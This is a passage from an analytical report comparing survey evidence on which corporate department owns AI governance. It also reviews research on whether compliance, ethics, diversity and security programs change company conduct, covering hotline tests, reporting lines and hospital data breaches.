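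IT-led organizations differed in other ways that would lower their score. They made up 28% of the organizations that did not use AI, but only 10% to 14% of those that used it for purposes such as data analysis or customer service. Only 19% of respondents at organizations that did not use AI were confident, partly because many considered the Act irrelevant. Respondents could answer "Not in scope", as 23% of the whole sample did, and those answers reduced the share counted as confident. Ethics-led organizations had 43,460 employees on average, against 24,565 for the whole sample, and IAPP and Credo AI associate size with more mature programs. A fair comparison would match organizations by size, AI use and exposure to European law.

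Some of the groups were small. Ethics and compliance led at roughly 30 organizations, so each answer moved that group's result by about three percentage points. The evidence against internal audit is that 38% of its group had no confidence at all, which may mean only three people out of eight, since the percentages the report gives for that group are all multiples of one-eighth.

A later survey, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), reached the opposite conclusion about internal audit. The consulting firm collected responses from about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026, from people with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey used its own four-level maturity scale to score each organization. Those with a clear owner for responsible AI, particularly an AI-specific role or an internal audit or ethics team, had the highest average,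 at 2.6, while those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. This is weak evidence too, because governance is one of the five things the scale measures, so having a clear owner may itself raise the score. McKinsey also sells advice on the subject. Internal audit is a poor candidate in one survey and among the best in the other, which suggests that rankings of departments depend heavily on what a survey counts as success.

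### The 67% figure

In 2026, *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* in AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, cited IAPP for the finding that 67% of companies place primary responsibility for AI governance with the privacy function. That would be three times the share in the 2024 survey.

AdExchanger's figure probably comes from an infographic that accompanied IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. The infographic shows that 52% of organizations were confident of complying with the EU AI Act, then lists groups in which that share was higher. It was 67% among organizations "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". AdExchanger's sentence repeats that wording almost exactly, and a reader who missed the line about confidence would take 67% to be the share of companies that put privacy in charge.

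So the claim is very probably a misreading. A small doubt remains, because the same article says that 48% of companies lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals. That matches no budget figure in the 2025 report and may come from another IAPP survey. But in the interview that follows, Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, says there is no consistent model yet. She would be unlikely to say this if two-thirds of companies had made the same choice.

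This figure is easy to confuse with another from IAPP, whose 2025–26 salary survey found that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance responsibilities. That could include someone who reviews AI vendors' contracts twice a year. Troester-Falk cites the survey in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, an opinion piece for IAPP. He thinks privacy teams often take on work that nobody else has claimed, and recommends that they require monitoring but let engineers choose the methods. Privacy teams may have little time for this work, since ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, found that the median team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

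### How the sample shapes the answer

Casovan concedes that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". If people at privacy-led companies were twice as likely as others to answer the 2024 survey, a true share of about 12% would have appeared as 22%. The real ratio is unknown, but the survey probably overstates privacy's share, because a company with no privacy staff has nobody in the association to answer. IAPP's next survey, described in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), had the same limitation because it went to IAPP's own members. It had 74 questions and ran between April and June 2025, and more than 600 people responded.

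A respondent's job also affects what they take "AI governance" to mean. A privacy officer may think of impact assessments and data inventories, and an engineer of test results and access rights, so each could truthfully say that their own department leads it. For the same reason, surveys of security professionals would be biased toward security, and the 5% in IAPP's sample may be too low.

Respondents in other surveys named different owners. The Work in Progress Report's *Develop AI Trust & Accountability* cites an October 2025 survey by the consulting firm PwC in which 56% of executives named first-line teams such as IT and engineering. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, draws on BSI's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. Among the chief executives, 31% said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and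 risk. In Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), the most common owner was the chief information officer or head of IT, at 42% of organizations, followed by a chief data or AI officer at 16%.

These results do not show that responsibility moved from lawyers to technologists after 2024, because the survey questions differ. Schellman's figure covers who decides on buying and adopting AI, while BSI's combines strategy and investment with risk. A company could put its IT chief in charge of buying AI, its chief executive in charge of AI strategy and its privacy office in charge of oversight, and so be recorded with a different owner in each of the three surveys.

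Schellman's figure is relevant to reporting lines because, the company argues, an executive who chose an AI tool has a motive to judge it low-risk. IAPP and Credo AI found that where IT leads AI oversight, the senior employee most often reports to the chief information officer. At some companies, that officer will also have bought the tool.

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Schellman audits companies and certifies them against standards, and its article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions, so its percentages deserve little weight. BSI sells training and other services for an AI management standard, but it states its sample and concedes, against its commercial interest, that there is "little evidence" that any single governance model consistently outperforms the others. Transcend's *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the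 IAPP Global Summit* (2026) is weaker evidence because it reports the answers of people who stopped at a software vendor's conference booth. Zapier, which sells workflow automation, surveyed 200 technical staff and leaders at large companies for *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* and concluded that governance is now the biggest barrier to spreading AI through an organization.

### Monitoring after launch

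No survey here directly measures how many companies check what their AI systems do after launch. The closest figure is from BSI, which reports that 35% of organizations formally assess AI system performance. "Performance" could mean speed, accuracy or money saved, and an assessment could happen just once, before launch. So the share that regularly examine live answers for harm may be well below 35%, although some companies may do it informally and not count it.

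BSI also cites a March 2026 survey by Foundry, a technology publisher, of 662 IT leaders and 249 other business users. In the survey, 83% of organizations had or planned an AI steering committee or task force, 53% had a formal approval process and 47% had formal measures of success. Including plans in the 83% exaggerates the gap between it and the other two figures. The measures of success may also be about financial return.

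The largest source avoids self-selected respondents by using documents. For Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), researchers had a language model extract information from the public reports and policies of 2,972 large companies. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries. The share of companies reporting each arrangement fell as the arrangement came closer to the AI system itself:

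- 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee.
- 31% reported a team or other resource for AI governance, most often a data protection officer.
- 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems.
- 2.7% reported a formal registry of their AI models.

Decoupling theory predicts this pattern, but differences in disclosure alone could also produce it. An annual report has an obvious place to mention a board committee but none to mention a model registry. When a company did not mention a control, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO recorded insufficient information rather than concluding that the control did not exist. Their report says that 72% of companies do not report any AI impact assessment, but a Thomson Reuters article misreported this as 72% conducting none.

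Incident counts do not establish whether oversight follows what the AI does. About 8% of the organizations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI-related incident, roughly the same as a year earlier, yet shutdowns and rollbacks were common in the Sinch survey that Delcourt cites. The samples differ, and the definitions presumably do too. A company may also report few incidents because it never looks for them, and a survey limited to known incidents provides no way to distinguish that company from a safe one.

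Some companies test how their AI behaves, and the department in charge does not have to be a technical one. At TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, the Data & Trust Office, which has roots in privacy and data ethics, runs a "purple team" that any employee can join. Its members attack AI tools before release to look for weaknesses and fixes, so the office examines what a system does as well as its paperwork. This is TELUS's own account, and testing before release would not catch problems introduced by a later update.

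Old figures on companies' oversight arrangements may mislead, because AI systems have changed. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among those at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling up AI agents, which can carry out several steps of work on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. IAPP's respondents described their arrangements two years before the McKinsey survey.

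### What boards hear

Estimates of board attention range from 14% to 54%, largely because they measure different things. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 40% of companies publicly report board or committee oversight. Schellman found that 54% regularly report on AI governance to the board or an equivalent body. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of the UNESCO report, states that 14% of boards regularly discuss AI. A board can be formally responsible for AI and receive a quarterly paper on it without discussing the paper.

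Less is known about what the papers contain. Schellman found that they tend to describe broad trends rather than specific gaps, and that only 36% of boards regularly discuss the risks of AI from outside suppliers, which is the AI most deployers use. In IAPP's survey, only 10% of respondents complained of a lack of board support, while 61% lacked metrics to report. Boards may well be sympathetic and still not learn much, and these conditions favor Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence.

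### Whether structure follows use or outside pressure

The surveys give mixed support to the first prediction from decoupling theory, that outside pressure explains the amount of formal AI governance better than actual use of AI does. Formal governance does follow use to some extent. For each main purpose in IAPP's survey, about half of the organizations using AI for that purpose had an AI governance committee, compared with 9% of organizations not using AI. But 30% of the organizations not using AI were already working on AI governance. IAPP and Credo AI interpret this as foresight, though it could also reflect preparation for regulators or customers.

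Among the companies that name a governance framework they follow, 53% cite the EU AI Act, even though nearly half operate outside the EU. Communication services companies name a framework most often, at 34%, and energy companies least often, at 3%, although a quarter of energy companies report an AI strategy. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO observe that the leading sectors are the ones where both AI use and scrutiny are highest, so these figures cannot separate the effect of AI use from the effect of scrutiny. Separating them would require comparing companies that have equally risky AI systems but different audiences, and none of these surveys measured that risk.

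## Studies of compliance departments and whether they change conduct

Surveys show where companies have put AI oversight but give little evidence of whether the department in charge changes what the company does. Research on compliance programs for bribery, fraud and workplace discrimination goes back further and is more useful on that question, because it compares companies' programs with violations, staffing records and responses to test calls. None of these studies involved AI. Most are American, partly because US law gives companies a strong incentive to set up compliance programs.

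### Programs that reduce liability

In 1991 the US Sentencing Commission issued guidelines that let a convicted company pay a lower fine if it had an effective program for preventing and detecting crime. Courts and regulators give companies similar credit in other areas of law. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that such rules reward the appearance of a program. The visible parts, such as a code of conduct, training and a complaint procedure, are easy to copy. A court that examines them after a crime has trouble telling a working program from an imitation, and the crime doesn't prove that the program was ineffective, because the guidelines allow that an effective program will sometimes fail. A company that profits from breaking the law could therefore set up a program, keep breaking the law and face a smaller penalty when caught. Honest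 companies have to buy the same expensive features, since without them they would be treated more harshly when an employee eventually breaks the law.

Some of the court decisions that Krawiec cites show how little a compliance program may need to contain. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted that a Tennessee state agency had taken reasonable care to prevent sexual harassment. The agency had a policy, a two-hour training session, and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court declined to treat the company as knowing about the harassment because the complaints had not gone through the official channels. An AI policy that recognized only reports on an official form could have a similar effect if engineers discussed a fault in their own chat channel instead.

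Krawiec found only three large studies of whether programs like those in the guidelines deter crime, and none found that they did. In one, M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of conduct of 485 corporations with the actions that four federal agencies took against those corporations from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship. In another, Marie McKendall and colleagues looked at violations of workplace safety law. The programs made no difference to violations in general, but companies whose programs had more of the recommended features had more willful and repeated violations. Managers are especially likely to know about such violations, so McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies were using their programs as cover.

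The link with willful violations also has a more innocent explanation, which is that companies with dangerous factories, or that inspectors have already caught, have more reason to build large safety programs. Evidence on codes of conduct is also limited. Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, and they could not give specific examples of the code changing their behavior. Some had never referred to it, but people may absorb a rule without remembering where they learned it. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Her main claim is that the law relies heavily on programs that nobody has shown to work.

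The scholars Krawiec criticizes see advantages in letting companies work out the details of a vague law. Susan Sturm studied efforts to reduce discrimination at Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot, and concluded that a successful remedy has to fit the particular workplace, which outside rules cannot do well. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that companies in some fields write their own rules, monitor themselves and punish breaches. Michael Dorf favored having courts check how employers monitor their workplaces. Krawiec does not dispute Sturm's findings at the three employers but doubts that they hold generally, because companies and their advisers gain from filling in the law's details to suit themselves. Sturm had already warned that courts might approve useless procedures without scrutiny. Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can tell a good program from a poor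 one, which requires a measure of conduct.

### Ethics programs and outside pressure

*Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) uses a survey and archival records to examine why some companies connect their ethics program to everyday management, while others have one that could disappear without anyone working differently. An integrated program might make ethical conduct part of each manager's performance review, while an easily decoupled one might consist of a code and an annual mailing.

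Weaver and colleagues' results generally supported their expectation that outside pressure encourages programs that are easy to decouple from daily work. Commitment from top executives encouraged both these programs and integrated ones. The results fit the prediction that outside pressure will produce formal AI governance, and suggest that this governance may be shallow unless senior executives want more. They also mean that an executive's sincere interest in AI safety does not guarantee an integrated program. The study explains what kind of program companies had, but leaves open whether employees at companies with integrated programs behaved better.

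A companion survey by the same researchers, summarized in the University of Delaware's *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, shows how limited some programs were. Of 254 large corporations, 98% had an ethics code or policy. At 137 of them, a single officer was formally responsible for ethics, but more than half of these corporations said the officer spent at most 10% of their time on it. Only 19 had an officer who spent more than 90%. Slightly over half of the 254 corporations had a telephone line for questions and complaints, and a quarter of those lines received no more than one call a month per 10,000 employees. Employees may have had little to report, or they may not have known about the line or trusted it. The officers' hours are easier to interpret, and a privacy chief who has added AI governance to a full-time job could have similarly little time for it.

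A later study by Stevens, Steensma, Harrison and Cochran, summarized by Newswise, found that pressure to use ethics codes worked far better when it came from customers, suppliers and shareholders than when it came from regulators, courts and interest groups. The second group mattered less to executives, and its pressure often led companies to adopt policies without carrying them out. On this evidence, a hospital that refuses to buy an AI scheduling service without seeing its error rate might have more influence than an official who asks whether the seller has an AI policy. However, executives can consult a code and still make bad decisions.

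*Compliance and values oriented ethics programs*, a survey of employees at one large financial company, is more encouraging than Krawiec's review. Employees' belief that the ethics program existed to affirm ethical values was associated with seven outcomes in their attitudes and behavior. However, people who like their employer may think well of both its program and their colleagues' conduct, so the survey is weak evidence that the program caused these outcomes.

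### Calling the hotline

A more direct way to find out whether part of a program works is to use it. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested employee hotlines for reporting misconduct. US law effectively requires listed companies to let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously, and prosecutors and judges can take a hotline into account when deciding how to treat a company. Soltes sent four inquiries to each of nearly 250 firms, asking for advice on what to do about possible manipulation of financial statements, bribery, harassment and discrimination.

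Soltes encountered at least one obstacle at one-fifth of the firms. The twelve kinds of obstacle included disconnected phone lines, bounced emails and links to the wrong website. About 10% of firms did not respond promptly. These figures match the study's 2018 draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, which reported that more than 90% of firms answered promptly and concluded that critics had overstated how often companies ignore allegations.

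Nine in ten firms answered hotline inquiries promptly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most hotlines exist only for show. They were about as likely to respond about harassment and discrimination as about financial misconduct, even though the law on hotlines mainly concerns accounting. But a reply is only the beginning of an investigation, and some replies were worrying. When asked about bribery, firms whose characteristics predicted weak internal controls tended to say that it was fine to go ahead, without asking for more information. Those firms were also more likely to discourage anonymous reports, as 13% of the whole sample did.

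Soltes gives the example of ADT, a home security company whose hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year. According to the company's forensic audit manager, nobody adequately investigated them before 2014. One scheme prompted more than seven calls over two years and cost the company over $100,000. A proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. ADT might well have passed a test that only measured whether someone answered the hotline. Most people who report misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, tried their employer first (83% in the SEC's 2018 report). That figure exaggerates how often internal reports fail, because people whose employers solved the problem have little reason to contact the SEC.

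The obstacles probably lasted because nobody was checking for them. Soltes notes that auditors do not traditionally test whether a hotline works, and that regulators historically had not either. He suggests that investigators call a company's hotline before giving the company credit for having one. An auditor could test AI oversight the same way, by sending a realistic report of a harmful AI answer through the official channel and recording who reads it, how long they take and whether anyone restricts the system. A test that ended at the first reply would have the same limitation as the hotline study.

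### Training compared with responsibility

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, studied diversity programs using data on results that did not come from the programs themselves. Medium-sized and large private employers in the US must report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government each year. The researchers combined these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had adopted various diversity programs. They then estimated how the makeup of a workplace's management changed after it adopted a program, allowing for national trends and for factors such as the workplace's size and the local labor force.

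The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group while a measure was in place. The odds are the number of managers in the group divided by the number outside it.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
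| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programs | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring programs | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

At workplaces that set up a diversity committee, the estimated share of managers who were white women rose from an average of 23.0% to 26.2%, and the share who were Black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

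Plans, committees and dedicated staff had the most consistent results, and Kalev and colleagues say this is because all three make a particular person or group responsible for progress. A manager with production targets can easily neglect a goal that everyone shares, but a diversity officer who reviews the figures each year can keep bringing it up. Training was more effective for white women where the employer had also made someone responsible. Among employers without a federal contract, the odds fell by 9% for white women and 11% for Black women after training began. Results were significantly better at federal contractors, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

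Outside enforcement made management more diverse when it involved examining the employer. Signing a federal contract, which imposed affirmative action rules, did not have this effect by itself. After a government compliance review, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and Black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose for all three groups. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that legal pressure only produces paperwork.

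These results are also relevant to Krawiec's review, which appeared three years earlier. McKendall's study of safety violations had covered every compliance program feature that the sentencing guidelines recommended except the appointment of a specific person to be responsible for the program. Of the recommended features, that one most resembles the measures that worked best in Kalev and colleagues' data. Some of the early evidence may therefore have been disappointing because studies examined codes and training without checking whether anyone was in charge.

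However, employers chose when to adopt each measure. A new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and promote more women for the same reason, and comparing a workplace with its own past does not rule this out. The federal reports also grouped nearly all management jobs together, so the study cannot show whether anyone reached the executive ranks. Later evidence on training is stronger. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) describe a review that found small or no effects from diversity training, and a large field experiment in which antibias training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination.

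If the pattern carries over to AI, a company would gain more from making someone responsible for a system's behavior than from sending every employee to a course on responsible AI. But the diversity staff could track a number that they had not devised themselves and that measured the outcome they were supposed to change. An AI overseer may have no equivalent, and without a measure of the system's errors may end up counting completed courses.

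### Should compliance report to the general counsel?

AI governance reports to the general counsel more often than to any other executive, so a long-running dispute about the compliance chief is relevant. In 2024, 53% of compliance chiefs at public companies reported to the general counsel and 30% to the chief executive, according to the recruiting firm BarkerGilmore. Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, cites these figures in an article for Corporate Compliance Insights.

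Burke favors independence because the two jobs can call for opposite decisions. The general counsel defends the company and may prefer to stay silent about a possible violation until there is more evidence, while the compliance chief may want to report it to the authorities at once. If the compliance chief works for the general counsel, the chief executive may hear only the lawyer's view. Burke also quotes the compliance consultant Donna Boehme, who argues that most of the skills in a good compliance department have nothing to do with law. The same conflict could arise at a clinic that uses an AI telephone assistant. Its lawyer might worry that regular tests of the assistant would create a written record of errors that a future plaintiff could use, while the person responsible for patients' safety would want those tests.

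Some officials agree with the case for separation. The inspector general of the US health department has advised drug companies that it is generally unwise to put compliance under the general counsel or the finance chief, and settlements with companies accused of misconduct consistently require separation. In *The Role and Place of Compliance Within Life Sciences*, a paper funded by an association of drug company compliance staff, Boozang and Glynn (2018) discuss this advice and conclude that separation is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence but makes it more likely. They think a compliance chief needs, among other things, prompt access to information, a say in how the company resolves a problem, adequate resources, and competence. A company could grant or withhold all of these whether the chief reports to the general counsel or to the board.

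Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, is the best-known defender of the general counsel's role in compliance. In Corporate Counsel's *Don't Divorce the GC and Compliance Officer* (2010), he points out that compliance covers many subjects, such as competition, employment and environmental law, and that the experts in these subjects already work for the general counsel or the finance chief. An independent compliance department would have to hire a second set of experts or do without. Heineman would have the compliance chief report to both executives and concentrate on process, such as by ensuring the company has a single code, consistent training and a fair system for complaints.

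Heineman responds to the worry about independence by pointing to culture. He argues that the chief executive of a good company wants candid advice and gets it, and that no reporting line will help in a bad one. This leaves out the many companies in between, where executives mean well but dislike delays, and where a second route to the board might help. He also assumes that leaders can set the culture, although Langevoort (2016) argues that corporate cultures often resist ethical exhortation and "tone at the top". But Heineman does want the compliance chief to have access to the board at any time, including to report misconduct by the general counsel, which brings his proposal closer to his opponents' position than the title suggests.

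The legal scholar Michele DeStefano doubts that separating compliance from the legal department delivers what its supporters promise. For The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), she interviewed 70 general counsels and compliance officers at large American corporations. She worries that a new compliance chief may get an impressive title but little influence, because the chief executive still trusts the general counsel more. Employees may also see the compliance chief as an outsider and an informer, and avoid them. Separation might also make the company less transparent. Courts are wary of confidentiality claims when the same lawyer handles legal and compliance matters, but if a separate compliance officer consults the legal department, the company has a better argument that the conversation was confidential legal advice.

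DeStefano did not choose her interviewees at random, and she presents her conclusions as hypotheses. She also cites research by Rosen and colleagues, who found that companies with a lawyer in charge of compliance were more aware of legal risk and felt that regulators were watching them more closely. They also found that lawyers were worse than other professionals at creating effective programs. A legal department might therefore be good at persuading executives to take AI risk seriously but the wrong department to design the tests.

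Survey data from LRN, a company that sells ethics and compliance advice and training, seem mixed on whether compliance programs do better under a general counsel. Governance Intelligence's *Two hats better than one for ethics and compliance outcomes, says LRN* (2015) compares programs whose heads reported directly to the chief executive. Those led by a general counsel who doubled as compliance chief scored higher on average on LRN's effectiveness index than those led by a dedicated compliance chief. But Ethical Systems' *Compliance Program Effectiveness Index* describes an LRN report in which programs that reported to the chief executive or the board did substantially better than those that reported to the general counsel.

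The two results are compatible. In the 2015 comparison, both kinds of compliance chief already had a direct line to the chief executive, so it does not test whether compliance should report to the general counsel. Together, the results suggest that access to top leadership matters more than whether the compliance chief is a lawyer. The evidence is weak, because the scores rely on companies' self-assessments, and a general counsel who also runs compliance may rate the program generously. LRN itself warned that the dual role puts a person on a "slippery slope" toward a conflict between defending the company and dealing with its misconduct, according to The Global Legal Post.

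A 2025 survey by Corporate Compliance Insights has a similar weakness. Of the compliance officers who reported to a legal department, 27% called that arrangement ineffective, more than twice the rate for any other reporting line. Burke cites this in favor of independence. The survey shows that many compliance officers dislike working for lawyers, but it didn't measure whether their companies broke the law more often.

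### Compliance chiefs and misconduct

Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise*, studied violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. They found that companies whose compliance chief held a more senior position were more likely to violate it. Liu and colleagues conclude that promoting the compliance chief can allow a company to be more aggressive, which would make the promotion a "compromise" instead of a control.

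That conclusion may be right, but the association alone does not establish it, because a company's exposure to bribery could explain both the promotion and the violation. An oil company that negotiates with officials in many countries has more opportunities for bribery than a chain of American dentists, and more reason to want a senior compliance chief. A statistical analysis can adjust for this selection effect only as far as researchers can measure exposure.

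Violations may also lead companies to promote their compliance chiefs. One of DeStefano's interviewees said that several of the first companies to create compliance departments did so while resolving a major mishap. Heineman cites a settlement that required the drug company Pfizer to have its compliance chief report directly to the chief executive. Researchers who study such a company after the promotion will find both a senior compliance chief and a record of violations, even if the promotion prevented further crimes. A powerful compliance chief may also uncover bribes that a junior one would have missed. Because researchers can count only the violations that come to light, better detection can raise the count even when conduct hasn't worsened.

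Liu and colleagues also found that companies with more prominent compliance chiefs paid higher audit fees, even when there had been no violation. They take this as a sign that auditors see the promotion as a risk. But auditors may charge these companies more because they were already risky, which would fit the selection explanation equally well. The order of events would help decide between the explanations, because a promotion cannot have caused bribes that began before it. It would be even more convincing to compare similar companies, some of which had to promote their compliance chief for a reason unrelated to their own conduct.

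The same problem would affect a study of AI oversight. Companies with the riskiest AI systems may appoint the most senior AI officers, and those officers may find more failures. In the Sinch survey, companies with mature governance shut down AI agents more often, a result that is ambiguous for the same reason. Neither that result nor the bribery study is a good reason to give the person in charge a lower rank.

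S. Burcu Avci and H. Nejat Seyhun studied 131 securities fraud cases from 1996 to 2014 that each settled for at least $25 million, according to Bloomberg Law, and concluded that general counsels are not effective in a compliance role. *Why general counsels don't stop corporate crime* (University of Michigan, 2016) describes how some used inside knowledge of the fraud to profit from selling stock. But the sample includes only companies that had faced a large fraud claim, so it can't show how many frauds general counsels prevented elsewhere, or whether an independent compliance chief would have done better in these cases.

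Khanna (2018), in *An Analysis of Internal Governance and the Role of the General Counsel*, reviews the empirical research on corporate wrongdoing and on proposals for a compliance chief who reports to the board. Khanna thinks this independence is often valuable but may reduce the information the compliance chief receives, because some employees may be less willing to confide in a compliance chief than in the general counsel. This could sometimes lead to more wrongdoing, although careful design might reduce the problem. Khanna calls for more empirical research on which effect is larger. From this evidence, we can't say with much confidence whether moving compliance out of the legal department reduces or increases misconduct.

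Independence could limit access to information less in AI oversight than in fraud investigation. A fraud investigator often depends on someone deciding to talk, while someone overseeing an AI system can learn a good deal about its behavior from its logs without anyone's cooperation. The overseer still needs colleagues to explain how they use the system's answers and whether they have stopped checking them.

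### Outsourced compliance chiefs

Some companies hire an outside firm to act as their compliance chief. This separates the role from the legal department, but the outsider has fewer chances to hear employees' concerns and depends on the client for fees. In November 2015, the SEC's examination staff published observations on investment firms that had done this. The staff examined about 20 firms and interviewed compliance chiefs and senior employees to judge whether the programs were effective, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Exam Staff Shares Observations on Outsourced Chief Compliance Officers*.

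Two other law firms emphasized different parts of the results. Morrison & Foerster's *OCIE Cautions Advisers About Outsourcing Compliance Activities* reports that the programs were generally effective, with room for improvement in some cases. Orrick stresses that several outsourced compliance chiefs had not implemented effective programs. Both summaries can be accurate if most programs worked and a minority did not.

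The examiners' approach was better than reviewing documents alone, because an interviewer can ask senior employees what the compliance chief does and compare their answers with the written program. But it produces a judgment about the program, not a count of violations. About 20 examinations are also too few to establish how often outsourcing fails, and they can't show whether outsourcing caused the failures without a comparison with similar firms that had their own compliance chief. Based on these examinations, a deployer considering an outside firm to oversee its AI could ask employees how often they hear from that firm and whether it has ever changed how they use the system.

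## Studies of security and risk departments measured against breaches and losses

When a security department fails, the company may have to announce a data breach, and when a bank misjudges its risks, it loses money. Researchers can count these breaches and losses and compare them with how companies had organized their security and risk departments, which is harder to do for compliance. The main studies cover thousands of American hospitals and several hundred American banks. They predate generative AI, but they test whether an oversight department's structure is related to its results.

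### Security technology and hospital breaches

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) ask whether security technology prevents data breaches at hospitals that have it mainly to look well protected. They introduce the question with the example of a burglar alarm sticker, which can deter burglars even if the house has no alarm. They call adopting technology for appearance symbolic adoption. In substantive adoption, staff build the technology into their everyday work. A hospital that protects its wireless network with a weak, outdated form of encryption has adopted encryption only symbolically.

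The researchers followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, or roughly 80% of the country's hospitals. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used, including firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint readers. They then searched public sources for data breaches, including accidental ones and those employees caused.

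No database records whether a hospital's security is symbolic, so the researchers used a statistical method that looks for hidden groups. It sorted the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the years. In one group the likelihood rose steeply, and in the other it leveled off after 2006. The researchers then looked for characteristics that predicted a hospital's group. Hospitals in the worse group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, religious, slower to adopt unusual IT, and members of smaller hospital chains. The researchers had predicted from decoupling theory that symbolic adopters would have these characteristics, so they labeled this group symbolic adopters.

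Across all the hospitals, those with more security technologies were more likely to have a breach, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among symbolic adopters, having more technologies went with a likelihood of breach that grew over time. Among substantive adopters, the researchers found no clear change in either direction. For hospitals with an average number of technologies, the modeled yearly chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive adopters in 2006, and 38 points higher in 2013.

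Angst and colleagues conclude that security technology is more effective where hospitals integrate it deeply into their routines. Their data are good evidence that buying more tools is not enough, but weaker evidence of the reason. They did not observe how staff used the tools. Their model also sorted hospitals by their breach records, so one group was always likely to look worse than the other, and the case for calling that group symbolic depends on the characteristics of its members. But a small, old hospital may have outdated computers and too few people to maintain them, which could cause breaches even if its managers took security seriously. The researchers also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters but found the reverse. They later suggested that this was because research and training require good IT.

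The figures are also less reliable than they appear. Only about 2% of the hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, so if the model is right, the symbolic group can contain no more than about one hospital in twenty. The estimated effect of extra technology on the yearly trend was 0.06 in the symbolic group and 0.02 in the substantive one, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. The study's 938 breaches also include repeat counts of the same incident. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted one for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share an electronic patient index with the rest of their chain.

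The link between more technology and more breaches has no obvious explanation. Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches had prompted hospitals to buy technology by comparing purchases in one year with breaches in earlier and later years, and the results barely changed. They suggest that hospitals that publicize their defenses may attract hackers. They also cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered, so hospitals with good tools may find more of their breaches. Earlier studies by Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals with more security resources had fewer incidents. In at least one of those studies, they did not count a chain's breach against all its hospitals, which may explain some of the disagreement.

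The result for hospital chains suggests that outside pressure can produce more than paperwork. Angst and colleagues expected large chains to adopt security substantively, partly because regulators and the press watch them closely, and the data fit. They also cite Levin (2006), who found that hospitals were more likely to adopt a quality management program substantively if an accrediting body actively inspected them and enforced its rules. But large chains also have more money, so the hospital data cannot show how much of the difference is due to scrutiny.

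### Meeting a security standard and being secure

There is little evidence on whether organizations that meet a security standard have fewer breaches. The hospital study cannot settle the question because federal security rules applied to the hospitals in general and the researchers did not measure how well each one complied. The rules let each hospital decide which security measures are reasonable for it, so two compliant hospitals could have very different defenses. Angst and colleagues reasonably infer from the continuing breaches that the required practices are insufficient, but there might have been many more breaches without the rules.

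Under US law, the government also pays hospitals to make "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which means using an approved type of system for a set share of the time. A hospital could reach that share with poorly secured software. In *Security failure in electronic health record systems*, Shoja and Marakas (2019) set out to examine how meaningful use and security spending affect the likelihood of a breach. They expected a higher risk at hospitals that adopt the systems symbolically. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but it is not yet evidence that meeting the standard leaves hospitals exposed.

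A stronger test would compare how many breaches organizations had in the few years after narrowly passing or narrowly failing a security audit, because the two groups would be similar in most other ways. If they had equally many breaches, the audit standard would probably be measuring something other than security, although the organizations that failed might also have fixed their problems after the audit.

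### The CISO's reporting line

Most chief information security officers (CISOs) report to the executives who run the systems they are supposed to protect. CSO Online (2026) cites a survey by IANS Research and Artico Search in which 64% of CISOs reported within IT, typically to the chief information officer or chief technology officer, and 11% reported to the chief executive. About 5% reported to each of the finance chief, the chief risk officer and legal counsel.

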